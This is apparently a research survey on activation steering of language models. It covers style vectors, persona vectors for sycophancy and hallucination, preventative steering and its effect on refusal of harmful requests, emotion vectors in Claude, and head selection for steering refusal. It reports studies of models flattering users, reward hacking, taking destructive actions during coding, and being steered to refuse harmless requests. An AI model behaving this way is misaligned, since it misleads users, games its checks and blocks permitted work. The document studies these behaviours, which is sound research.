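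An LLM judge gave each steered reply two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence. For each trait, the researchers tried two layers and a range of coefficients, then chose the setting with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75. The results are therefore close to the best case for each vector, although the search used only five questions per setting.

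Steering still failed for some traits. Llama's outputs more often showed too little of the trait, while Qwen's more often became incoherent. Steering towards emojis worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, and steering towards onomatopoeia worked very well in Llama but not in Qwen. Six traits were among the ten best in both models, and six were among the ten worst in both.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text and resemble a model's usual output, and worst for unconventional traits that appear only in places. Rhyme, for example, matters most at the ends of lines. Sorting the 12 consistent traits by whether they affect the whole text gives this table:

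| | Affects the whole text | Appears in places |
|---|---|---|
| Among the best in both models | Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone | Rhetorical questions, all-caps emphasis |
| Among the worst in both models | Tweet style, third-person perspective, question-and-answer structure, screenplay | Rhyme, conditional expressions |

Both rows have four traits on the left and two on the right, so the distinction doesn't separate successes from failures. A few placements are debatable, but moving one or two traits wouldn't produce a strong pattern.

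Familiarity explains the ranking better. Chat models often write bullet points, numbered steps and formal prose without being asked, and rarely write screenplays or rhymes. But the scores measure how much of a trait the steered text contains, not how much steering added, so a vector that does very little could score well if the model already often writes bullet points. Subtracting each trait's score without steering would show how much of the ranking comes from the vectors.

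Another possible explanation is that the same vector pushes every token in the same direction. That suits a formal tone, but a rhyme needs a particular sound at a particular place, and a question-and-answer structure has to switch from asking to answering. *Steer Like the LLM* observes that a prompt's influence varies between tokens, so prompting may work better for these styles. Subbiah and colleagues didn't vary the steering strength from token to token, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

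It is also hard to predict from the activations which traits can be steered. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) covers 50 behaviours, including style cues, personality traits and impressions of public figures. How well a vector separated the two groups of activations did not predict steering success. This conflicts with the multiple-choice experiments, where clear separation was one of the better predictors. The conflict is a reason not to rely on those predictors for written text.

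### From short questions to summaries and emails

Subbiah and colleagues built and tuned the vectors with short, general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. They then asked the models to summarise documents or write emails about them, in 225 tasks based on a benchmark for personalised writing.

Many traits became much weaker on the new tasks, especially in summaries. Headings and second-person narration transferred badly in both models. The researchers suggest that summaries are usually impersonal, so the models are less likely to add a distinctive style. Tweet style was one of the worst traits on the original questions, but both models expressed it much more strongly on the new tasks. When a vector fails, the request may therefore be as much the cause as the trait.

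Part of the change could also come from the scoring. The judge in the original test scored replies from 0 to 100, while the writing tasks used a different judge and a scale from −2 to 2. Scoring both sets of replies with both judges would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the judge.

### Several styles at once

A real user may want a text that is informal, funny and brief. The simplest approach is to add a vector for each trait, but the vectors can interfere with each other and their combined size can push activations out of the normal range. Subbiah and colleagues tried several ways of combining them. These are the results for two traits on the original questions, with the change in trait score measured against using each vector alone:

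| Method | Qwen: change in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

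Every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression, and only the equal-length methods kept coherence above 75. On the summaries and emails, trait scores fell further as the researchers added a third and fourth vector. With four vectors, most methods scored zero or below, meaning the judge saw either no sign of the requested styles or their opposites.

The equal-length methods became more coherent as the number of vectors grew, and simple arithmetic explains why. They shrink each of the $n$ vectors to length 1, average them, and multiply by a fixed coefficient $\alpha$:

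$$h' = h + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{v_j}{\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

Each trait's vector has length only $\alpha/n$. If the vectors are perpendicular, their sum has length $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$. With $\alpha = 58$, the value for Qwen at layer 20, going from two traits to four cuts the length of each vector from 29 to 14.5 and the length of the sum from 41 to 29. The text is more coherent because the steering is weaker. Subbiah and colleagues suggest increasing $\alpha$ with the number of traits, but that would bring back some of the damage and add another setting to tune.

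### Three heads for style

The attention heads that carry a user's doubt suggest that steering only the parts of the model that produce the style could limit such damage. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and a helpless "loser".

They computed a difference in means for each persona at many points in the model. In the residual stream, its direction changed sharply after one attention layer and then stayed nearly constant, which suggests that this layer writes the persona into the stream. To find the heads responsible, they split the layer's vector $u$ into the contributions $u_i$ of its heads and scored each one by a dot product:

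$$u = \sum_i u_i, \qquad s_i = u_i \cdot u$$

Suppose three heads contribute (3, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The total is (2, 1), and the scores are 6, 1 and −2. The first head contributes the most to the total, and the third partly cancels the first head's contribution.

In each model, the same three heads had high scores for all six personas. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. When they prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and set high-scoring heads in a few layers to zero, the persona largely disappeared, but the model stayed coherent and kept its general knowledge. Setting random heads to zero had no such effect.

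They then compared steering the three heads with steering the residual stream. They measured the average trait score each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, steering the heads reached 60.7, while steering the residual stream reached 17.8 at one position and 29.6 at another. In tests of adding and suppressing each persona, the heads did best in 11 of 12 for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were inducing evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For hallucination, the heads reached 38.5 and the residual stream 56.3.

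This is good evidence that where a model is steered affects how coherent its text remains. The researchers' explanation is that steering the residual stream amplifies unrelated information, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it directly. Whether the heads control style in general is less clear. Humour and passion affect how a text sounds, but none of the six personas resembles rhyme, bullet points or a screenplay. In two larger models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, similar heads appeared in several layers, so finding them all may be harder.

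### Separating style from content

A vector made from restaurant reviews can represent food as well as praise. One remedy is to collect pairs of texts with the same content in two styles, but these take a lot of work to write. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) avoids the need for such pairs by changing the model instead of the text.

They fine-tune a small adapter, a set of extra weights that leaves the original ones untouched, on texts in one style, such as formal writing. A second adapter learns the opposite style. They run each text $d_i$ through the model with and without its adapter, average the activations over the tokens, and take the difference:

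$$\Delta v_i = f(M_{\text{adapter}}, d_i) - f(M_{\text{base}}, d_i)$$

The text is the same on both sides, so its content should mostly cancel, leaving the effect of the adapter. That effect can still include habits other than style that the adapter learned from its training texts. To reduce these, the researchers train the adapters to keep the two styles apart, and they retain only the eight dimensions along which the differences vary most. They then combine the differences with a kind of average that outliers affect less.

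In their main test, they steered models to answer general questions in more technical or simpler terms. An LLM judge scored difficulty and factual accuracy from 1 to 10:

| Model and method | Difficulty, steered to complex | Difficulty, steered to simple | Accuracy, steered to simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CAA from the last token | 5.37 | 4.18 | 7.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CAA averaged over tokens | 8.00 | 2.85 | 6.59 |
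| Qwen 2.5 7B, Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 2.77 | 6.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAA averaged over tokens | 6.62 | 1.97 | 4.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Causal-Steer | 7.22 | 1.92 | 4.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Causal-Steer from simple texts only | 7.81 | 2.16 | 5.18 |

Causal-Steer had the widest range in both models, but most of the improvement over ordinary CAA came from averaging over all tokens. When Wang and colleagues used only the last token in their own method, the two difficulty scores for Qwen were 4.26 and 4.73, so steering had almost no effect. Taking the difference without the adapter still gave scores of 7.90 and 2.85.

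*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) offers a possible reason. It finds that the best vectors come from activations recorded when a model is about to produce or continue a behaviour, and that text showing the behaviour isn't enough. At nearly every token in a styled reply, the model is about to continue the style, but at the last token the reply is over.

The adapter made a larger difference for formality. It scored 8.61 out of 10 when steering towards formal writing, compared with 6.83 for CAA averaged over tokens, but the two scored almost the same when steering towards informal writing. The adapter also worked with texts in only one style. For example, subtracting a vector learned from simple answers made answers more technical.

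Three people also compared replies produced by Causal-Steer, CAA and a method that blends two fine-tuned models. They judged replies to 50 questions without knowing which method had produced each one, and preferred Causal-Steer in 65.3 per cent of comparisons for technical answers and 59.3 per cent for simple ones.

Steering still didn't fully separate style from content. Simplifying Llama's answers lowered their accuracy to about 4 out of 10. The blending method kept accuracy at 7.26 but simplified the answers less, to a difficulty of 2.96. When the researchers steered formality and difficulty together, raising either one also raised the other. This could be a flaw in the vectors, or the model may have learned a real connection, since technical writing tends to be formal.

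### Against a prompt

An alternative to all these methods is to ask for the style in the prompt. Konen and colleagues added the sentence "Write the answer in a positive manner", which barely changed the sentiment of Alpaca's replies, though similar requests had more effect on emotions. Prompting has generally done better with newer models. The results for Causal-Steer on difficulty and formality include no comparison with prompting, so they don't show whether the adapter is worth training.

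*AxBench* (2025) made prompting the standard comparison for steering methods. The benchmark tests whether a method can work a given concept into a model's replies. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes a typical case, where the prompt asks for references to programming and the user then asks how to make a cake. Prompting beat the steering methods, and even simple alternatives beat sparse autoencoders. Programming is more a topic than a style, so the result is only indirect evidence about style.

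Later work has narrowed the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) chose autoencoder features more carefully and came close to the benchmark's fine-tuned reference model. *Steer Like the LLM* trains a small model to set the steering strength for each token by imitating a prompt, and compares well with prompting on AxBench and on personas. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) used the same judge to score prompts and single vectors. For some concepts, a long search found a vector that matched or beat the average prompt, but for others even the best vector scored well below it.

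Prompting still has a better record than steering overall. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) cites evidence that a vector made from an instruction has less effect than the instruction itself. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) says prompting often balances control and quality better. It also finds that steering only the first token, or the first few, often keeps much of the effect with less damage. Later tokens can attend to the steered ones, much as they attend to a prompt, so a style may last without steering every token.

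The most direct comparison for style comes from summaries. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, towards a topic, a sentiment or simpler language. They also wrote prompts for and against each property. These are the average scores for the smallest Llama model on news articles, where a lower readability score means simpler language:

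| Property | Steering at −2 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt for | Steering at 1 | Steering at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Simple language | 6.69 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |

Strong steering changed topic and sentiment much more than prompting did. Prompting was better at making language more complex and about as good at making it simpler. Doubling the steering strength made the summaries less simple. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally strong, because prompting improved more with size than steering did.

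Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries. Strong steering made models repeat themselves and invent facts that suited the requested tone, such as happy events that weren't in the article. This happened more with sentiment than with readability, which fits the invented hardships in Diallo and colleagues' example. A model can usually explain a disaster in shorter words, but an article about one contains little that a cheerful summary could use.

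Combining steering with a matching prompt gave the strongest control. In Gemma 3 12B, shifting average sentiment by half a point took a coefficient of about 1.5 with steering alone, but only 0.5 with the prompt added. The combination also increased the damage at high strengths, so its advantage is that a developer can use less steering.

### What a vector can add

The clearest benefit of a vector is that its strength can be adjusted by degrees. Readers in Diallo and colleagues' study perceived a fairly steady increase in most emotions as steering strength increased, and in Causal-Steer, formality and difficulty rose roughly in line with the coefficient. But Subbiah and colleagues had to tune the coefficient for each trait, and *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* finds that expression of a trait rises with the coefficient and then falls.

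A vector needs only examples, so it could also capture a style that is hard to describe, such as a particular writer's habits. Diallo and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is probably the best reason to prefer a vector to an instruction. But the main experiments used styles with familiar names, from joy to Shakespearean English, which a prompt could request. A writer's collected texts would also share subjects and opinions, which easily end up in the vector, as the restaurant reviews show.

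## Persona and emotion vectors: sycophancy as a character trait

Subbiah and colleagues built their style vectors with a method designed for personality traits. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* and applied it to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. It starts from a written description of the trait, so researchers don't have to collect examples. They use the resulting vector to detect that a model has become more sycophantic, steer the model while it writes, and stop fine-tuning from making it sycophantic.

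### From a description to a vector

The description of sycophancy is roughly that the model agrees with the user whether or not the user is right. The researcher turns this description into contrasting instructions, some to behave this way and others to do the opposite. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed the original procedure by combining 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction.

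As in Subbiah and colleagues' experiments, the vector is the difference in mean activations between answers written under the two kinds of instruction, with activations averaged over all the tokens of each answer. Before computing it, the researcher has an LLM judge score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. The judge later scores answers to new questions in the same way to measure the vector's effect.

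Using whole written answers avoids the lettered options that complicated contrastive activation addition. But the model is acting on an instruction, so the vector may represent a caricature of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Steering could amplify sycophancy in both, but the most steerable traits were mostly exaggerated styles. Hyperbole was in the top five for both models, and sycophancy and "excessive validation" were also in the top five for gpt-oss. The study didn't compare these vectors with random ones, so some of the increases could come from disturbing the model in general.

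The questions also influence which kind of sycophancy the vector represents. Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined the answers behind their sycophancy vector and found that few validated the user's emotions. Avoiding a direct answer and accepting the user's premise were more common. A vector made from such answers may do little to stop a model from flattering people about their feelings.

### Watching for a shift

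Researchers can monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along the persona vector (the projection) and checking whether this changes. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested this with system prompts that asked for a trait at five levels of strength. The projection rose roughly in line with the requested level, for sycophancy as well as other traits. This is an easy test because the prompts explicitly asked for the behaviour, and a gradual change that nobody requested would be harder to detect.

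In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied the same measurement to training data to study where sycophancy comes from. Chat models learn first from general text, then from example replies (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of preferred and rejected replies (preference training). Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. These results count against the view, held by many researchers, that preference training causes sycophancy because people often prefer replies that agree with them.

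Yang and colleagues then measured how strongly each training dataset activated a sycophancy vector. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. This fits the test results but is weaker evidence, because they made the vector from multiple-choice opinion questions instead of written answers, and they acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset causes sycophancy.

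Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors, including one for sycophancy, from OLMo 3 7B after only 0.22 per cent of its initial training, and these vectors still steered the finished chat model. Preference training made the sycophancy vector less effective, but Yang and colleagues, who studied the same model, found that this stage raised its scores on all three sycophancy tests by 2 to 4 points. We therefore can't judge how sycophantic a model is without steering by how well a vector steers it towards sycophancy.

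### Steering while the model writes

Subtracting the vector during a reply can suppress sycophancy with little loss of coherence. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Sycophancy scores fell below 6 per cent in all three models, while coherence stayed above 89 per cent. But the models weren't very sycophantic to begin with. Without steering, their sycophancy and hallucination scores ranged from 4 to 34 per cent.

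In Bohacek and colleagues' comparison, however, models remained more sycophantic with a persona vector than with the best system prompt. It is also unclear whether a vector has to target sycophancy, since role vectors such as the sceptic reduce it too. Kelkar and colleagues didn't directly compare role vectors with vectors that target sycophancy.

Steering every reply can also make a model less accurate on facts it has learned. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 facts that dated from after its original training. Its accuracy on those facts rose from about 6 to 93 per cent, but it also hallucinated more. Subtracting the hallucination vector during replies brought hallucination back to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37 per cent. When they used the vector during fine-tuning instead, accuracy was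 79 per cent at the same level of hallucination.

### Adding the vector during fine-tuning

This second method is called preventative steering. Surprisingly, it *adds* the vector for the unwanted trait. It works as follows:

1. During fine-tuning, the model predicts the training text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error.
2. If the text is sycophantic, moving the activations along the sycophancy vector reduces the error, so the optimiser changes the weights to produce that movement.
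3. In preventative steering, the researcher adds the vector to the activations throughout training. This supplies the movement from outside, so the optimiser has less reason to build it into the weights.
4. After training, the researcher stops adding the vector. The model keeps what it learned from the rest of the text, but loses the sycophantic push.

A simplified model with one adjustable number shows how this depends on the strength. Let $p$ be the projection on the sycophancy vector that the weights produce, $\alpha$ the amount the researcher adds, and $t$ the total that best fits the training text. The error and its slope are:

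$$L = (p + \alpha - t)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dp} = 2(p + \alpha - t)$$

Training changes $p$ until the slope is zero, at $p = t - \alpha$. If $p$ starts at 1, the results are:

| Training text | Best total $t$ | Amount added $\alpha$ | Final $p$, with the vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sycophantic | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Sycophantic | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 3 | −2 |

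When the model is trained on sycophantic text, adding the sycophancy vector at a strength of 3 keeps the model as sycophantic as it was before training, while a strength of 2 prevents only part of the increase. When it is trained on ordinary text, adding the same vector makes the model less sycophantic than it was before, because the optimiser has to cancel an increase in sycophancy that doesn't fit the text.

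Chen and Arditi observed something like the last row when they fine-tuned Qwen on ordinary medical answers with the sycophancy vector added. The model's sycophancy score fell from a modest starting level to about zero, and its general knowledge hardly changed. They present this as reassuring, and it may be. But they didn't check whether the model still agreed with users who were right, which needs testing when a method can push a model below its usual level of sycophancy.

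A real model has billions of weights to adjust, and it could learn sycophancy along directions the vector doesn't cover. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) examines the proposed mechanism more directly by measuring how much the training updates point along the trait's vector.

A prompt can serve the same purpose as the vector. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses training prompts that ask for the unwanted trait, so the model has less of it to learn. The model may still learn to show the trait when something in the context triggers it.

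### An audit of preventative steering

The case for preventative steering rested mainly on trait scores and general knowledge. Tang and colleagues' audit, from November 2026, added three tests of whether the model still refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned their three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100 per cent, and varied the strength of preventative steering from 0 to 3. The table shows the trait score at strength 3 and the share of harmful requests from one test, HarmBench, that succeeded at strengths 0 and 3:

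| Trait and model | Trait score at 3 (per cent) | Successful attacks at 0 (per cent) | Successful attacks at 3 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Hallucination, Qwen 7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Hallucination, Qwen 14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |
| Sycophancy, Llama 8B | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 7B | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 14B | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |

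The hallucination vector affected refusal much more than it affected hallucination. Most of the fall in successful attacks came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96 per cent. Coherence held steady and general knowledge scores changed by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, so the usual checks would not have revealed the change in refusal.

Much of this effect probably came from undoing damage done by fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on hallucinated answers were far more willing to fulfil harmful requests than those fine-tuned on sycophantic ones. One plausible reason is that hallucinated answers teach a model to reply where it should decline, and this carries over to harmful requests. The hallucination vector could then supply the push towards answering, so the weights don't have to learn it. Tang and colleagues didn't run the safety tests on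 the original models, so their results can't show whether steering only restored the lost refusals or raised refusals above their original level.

The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and they differed across the three safety tests. In the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench score did not change and the StrongREJECT score improved, falling from 67 to 61 per cent, but compliance with unsafe questions from XSTest rose from 42 to 59 per cent. In Llama, HarmBench got slightly worse and XSTest slightly better. The HarmBench change in Llama is too small to rely on, because the published percentages fit a set of 159 requests, which would mean that successful attacks rose from 13 to 19 in a single training run.

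Preventative steering also left a lot of sycophancy in place, especially in the two Qwen models. The steering may have been too weak. Tang and colleagues steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also steered one layer and, for other traits, got better results with a coefficient of 5 than with 1. Stronger steering might remove more sycophancy, but researchers would need to retest its effect on refusal.

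### Emotion vectors in Claude

Most of the experiments on steering sycophancy used open-weight models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, but Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories.

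They then steered Claude with individual emotion vectors. Steering towards positive emotions such as happy, loving and calm made its replies more sycophantic. Steering away from them reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher.

This is evidence that sycophancy can be steered in a large model that has been through a company's full training. It also shows a side effect that can't be seen from a sycophancy score alone, because a cold or dismissive reply can score well for not flattering the user. Other methods may avoid this trade-off, since subtracting a vector for "loving" directly makes text less warm, whatever it does to agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for praise and sycophantic agreement in open models, so a more targeted vector might reduce agreement with false claims without changing the tone.

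The link between emotion and sycophancy is less clear-cut in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 27 emotions and found two axes among them, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). They steered the model along each axis and counted how often it chose the user's side on two-option opinion questions.

On political questions, agreement with the user started at 78 per cent. Lowering valence reduced it to 47 per cent, in line with the Claude result. But on questions about language research, where agreement started at 97 per cent, lowering valence reduced it to 91 per cent and raising valence reduced it to 85 per cent. Arousal had a more consistent effect. On the political questions, lowering it reduced agreement to 61 per cent and raising it increased agreement to 84 per cent. In Claude, by contrast, steering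 towards "calm", a low-arousal emotion, increased sycophancy. The difference could come from the models, the vectors or the tests, since picking one of two opinions is a much narrower task than replying to a user.

Higher arousal also made Llama refuse less. Sun and colleagues suggest that words typical of refusal, such as "can't", and words typical of compliance, such as "Here", lie in different places along the emotional axes, so steering changes how likely each is. They have good evidence for this explanation of the refusal results, but it explains the sycophancy results less well, because choosing between two listed opinions doesn't depend on starting a reply with "Here" or "can't".

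#### Emotions or situations

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a later experiment in which Anthropic steered a more capable model with emotion and persona vectors. The experiment measured destructive actions during coding work rather than sycophancy. Researchers cut off transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue under steering. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". Reducing positive emotion may therefore have benefits besides lower sycophancy.

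Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, yet they have the same effect. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the vectors may represent situations instead of emotions. The paranoia and perfectionism vectors could both move the model towards text about someone proceeding carefully in a risky situation. Stories about an emotion also describe the circumstances that produce it, so a vector made from them can't distinguish the emotion from the circumstances.

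Peiris points to Sofroniew and colleagues' own results on reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Steering Claude towards "desperate" made it reward hack more often, but its text showed no sign of desperation. Steering it away from "calm" also increased reward hacking, and in this case the text was visibly agitated.

The same question applies to sycophancy, which Peiris doesn't discuss. The "loving" vector might represent affection, or it might represent a conversation between people who support each other and rarely disagree. If it represents that kind of conversation, subtracting it would move the model towards conversations between people who are less close, where disagreement and harshness are both more common. That would explain the trade-off without any special connection between harshness and honesty. Researchers could test this by building vectors from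 stories that vary the emotion and the relationship separately, such as one about a loving friend who disagrees, and seeing which vectors change sycophancy.

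## Refusal, sycophancy and verse compared in one experiment

Steering results may differ between refusal, sycophancy and style because the behaviours themselves differ, or because researchers used different models, vectors and scoring. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) held most of these choices constant in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. They used one procedure to make three models refuse harmless requests, criticise poems that the user loved, and answer questions in verse.

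The procedure, generative causal mediation (GCM), selects the attention heads to steer. The results are therefore also evidence about whether locating a behaviour inside a model makes it easier to control.

### Scoring a head by a whole reply

GCM starts from pairs of prompts that differ by one word and lead to contrasting replies. For sycophancy, the user shows the model a haiku, adds either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku", and asks for a critique. The model tends to praise the poem if the user loves it and criticise it if the user hates it. The researchers keep both prompts and both replies.

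GCM then uses causal mediation analysis to measure how much each head contributes to the difference. This analysis isolates the indirect effect, which is the part of an input's effect on the output that passes through one component. The model processes the "love" prompt, but with one head's activation copied from the run on the "hate" prompt. Any change in the output must come from that head. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys interpretability research in terms of causal mediation.

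Chen and colleagues used similar patching to find heads that carry a user's opinion, but they measured its effect on answer letters, which are single tokens. Criticism and verse take many tokens to develop, so GCM measures the probability of complete replies, each about 128 tokens long. The logarithm of a reply's probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(r \mid p) = \sum_t \log P(r_t \mid p, r_{<t})$$

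Let $p_o$ be the original prompt, $r_o$ the reply it normally produces and $r_c$ the contrasting reply. The model's leaning towards the contrasting reply is $m$, and the indirect effect of head $h$ is the change in $m$ when the researchers patch that head:

$$m = \log P(r_c \mid p_o) - \log P(r_o \mid p_o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}_h = m_{\text{patched at } h} - m_{\text{unpatched}}$$

Here is a calculation with invented numbers for a user who loves the haiku:

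| Run | Log-probability of the praise | Log-probability of the criticism | $m$ | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patching | −60 | −90 | −30 | |
| Head A patched | −66 | −84 | −18 | 12 |
| Head B patched | −63 | −92 | −29 | 1 |

Head A matters much more than head B. Patching head A multiplies the odds of the criticism relative to the praise by $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. But $m$ is still −18, so the praise remains far more likely. A head can rank highly without changing the reply by itself, so the researchers steer a group of top-ranked heads.

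The replies are fixed texts, so the researchers can rank the heads without having the model write anything or anyone judge its writing.

### Faster estimates and rival methods

Activation patching is slow because it needs a separate run for every head. Qwen 1.5 14B has 1,600 heads, 40 in each of its 40 layers, so 50 pairs of prompts require 80,000 patched runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is the slope of $m$ with respect to each number in a head's activation $z_h$:

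$$\mathrm{IE}_h \approx \big(z_h^{c} - z_h^{o}\big) \cdot \nabla_{z_h} m$$

Suppose head A's activation is (1, 2) on the original prompt and (3, 1) on the contrasting one, a change of (2, −1). If the gradient is (4, −2), the estimate is $2 \times 4 + (-1) \times (-2) = 10$, compared with the true effect of 12. The estimate is off because it treats the gradient as constant, when it actually changes with the activation.

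GCM's third variant, attention head knockouts, switches a head off and measures how the model's preference between the two replies changes. For comparison, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also chose heads at random and by the accuracy of linear probes, as Li and colleagues had done for truthfulness.

They then steered the chosen heads in three ways. The first added to each head's activation the difference between its average on the contrasting prompts and its average on the original prompts. The second, mean steering, replaced each head's activation with a scaled version of its average on the contrasting prompts. The third, representation fine-tuning (ReFT), trained a small change to the heads' outputs until the original prompt produced the contrasting reply.

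### Fifty pairs for each behaviour

The models were Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, OLMo 13B and SOLAR 10.7B, all with public weights. Each behaviour had a dataset of 50 pairs:

| Behaviour | What differs within a pair | Goal of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One word, different in every pair, which decides whether the model helps or refuses | Refuse a request that the model would normally fulfil |
| Sycophancy | "Love" or "hate" in the user's opinion of a haiku | Criticise a haiku that the user loves |
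| Verse | An instruction to respond in prose or in verse | Answer in verse despite the instruction to use prose |

The researchers tried ten steering strengths, from 1 to 10, and 12 group sizes, from the top 1 per cent of heads to all of them. With three models, three behaviours, five ways of choosing heads and three ways of steering, this made 16,200 settings.

LLM judges scored the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it scored 5 out of 5 for the target behaviour and 2 out of 2 for both relevance and fluency. The judges' pass-or-fail decisions matched a human evaluator's in 82 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the judging task.

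The refusal score has a weakness: the judge looked for hesitancy, and some replies hesitated but then answered the question. The researchers still found their scoring stricter than a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry".

### Choosing the heads

The next table gives average success over all ten strengths and 12 group sizes. The "Overall" column covers every model, behaviour and way of steering. The other columns cover only steering by difference in means, averaged over the three models from the published results:

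| How the heads were chosen | Overall (per cent) | Refusal (per cent) | Sycophancy (per cent) | Verse (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 40 | 42 | 76 | 36 |
| Attribution patching | 40 | 40 | 76 | 37 |
| Knockouts | 26 | 29 | 69 | 26 |
| Linear probes | 34 | 31 | 67 | 15 |
| Random | 27 | 22 | 59 | 14 |

Activation patching and attribution patching had the same overall average, so attribution patching, the faster method, performed about as well. These averages include steering strengths that were much too weak or too strong, so they better reflect how much a method tolerates a poorly chosen strength than how well it works once tuned.

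GCM's advantage over probes and random heads also depended on how the researchers steered. They made 18 comparisons for each way of steering, one for each combination of model, behaviour and rival method. At least one GCM variant was significantly better in 94 per cent of comparisons with difference in means, 78 per cent with mean steering and 44 per cent with ReFT. The training in ReFT can apparently compensate for a poor choice of heads. These percentages somewhat favour GCM, because its three variants gave it three chances to win each comparison.

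Probes were sometimes clearly better than activation patching for choosing heads. With mean steering towards verse, heads chosen with probes had an average success rate of 45 per cent in Qwen and 33 per cent in SOLAR, compared with 20 and 13 per cent for heads chosen with patching. Genadi and colleagues had also found probes useful for choosing heads to reduce capitulation. Patching is the better default for difference in means, but these results don't support abandoning probes.

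The published significance tests overstate the certainty of the overall advantage. They compare methods over 3,240 matched settings and report p-values as low as $10^{-43}$ for the advantage over probes. But those settings all come from three models and three small datasets, and the results of steering the same heads at strengths of 6 and 7, for example, aren't independent. Testing more models and datasets would add more certainty than testing more settings.

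#### Why knockouts did worse

*Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, a July 2025 workshop version, reported that all of GCM's variants consistently beat the comparison methods. But in the larger experiment, knockouts did worse than probes overall and no better than random heads.

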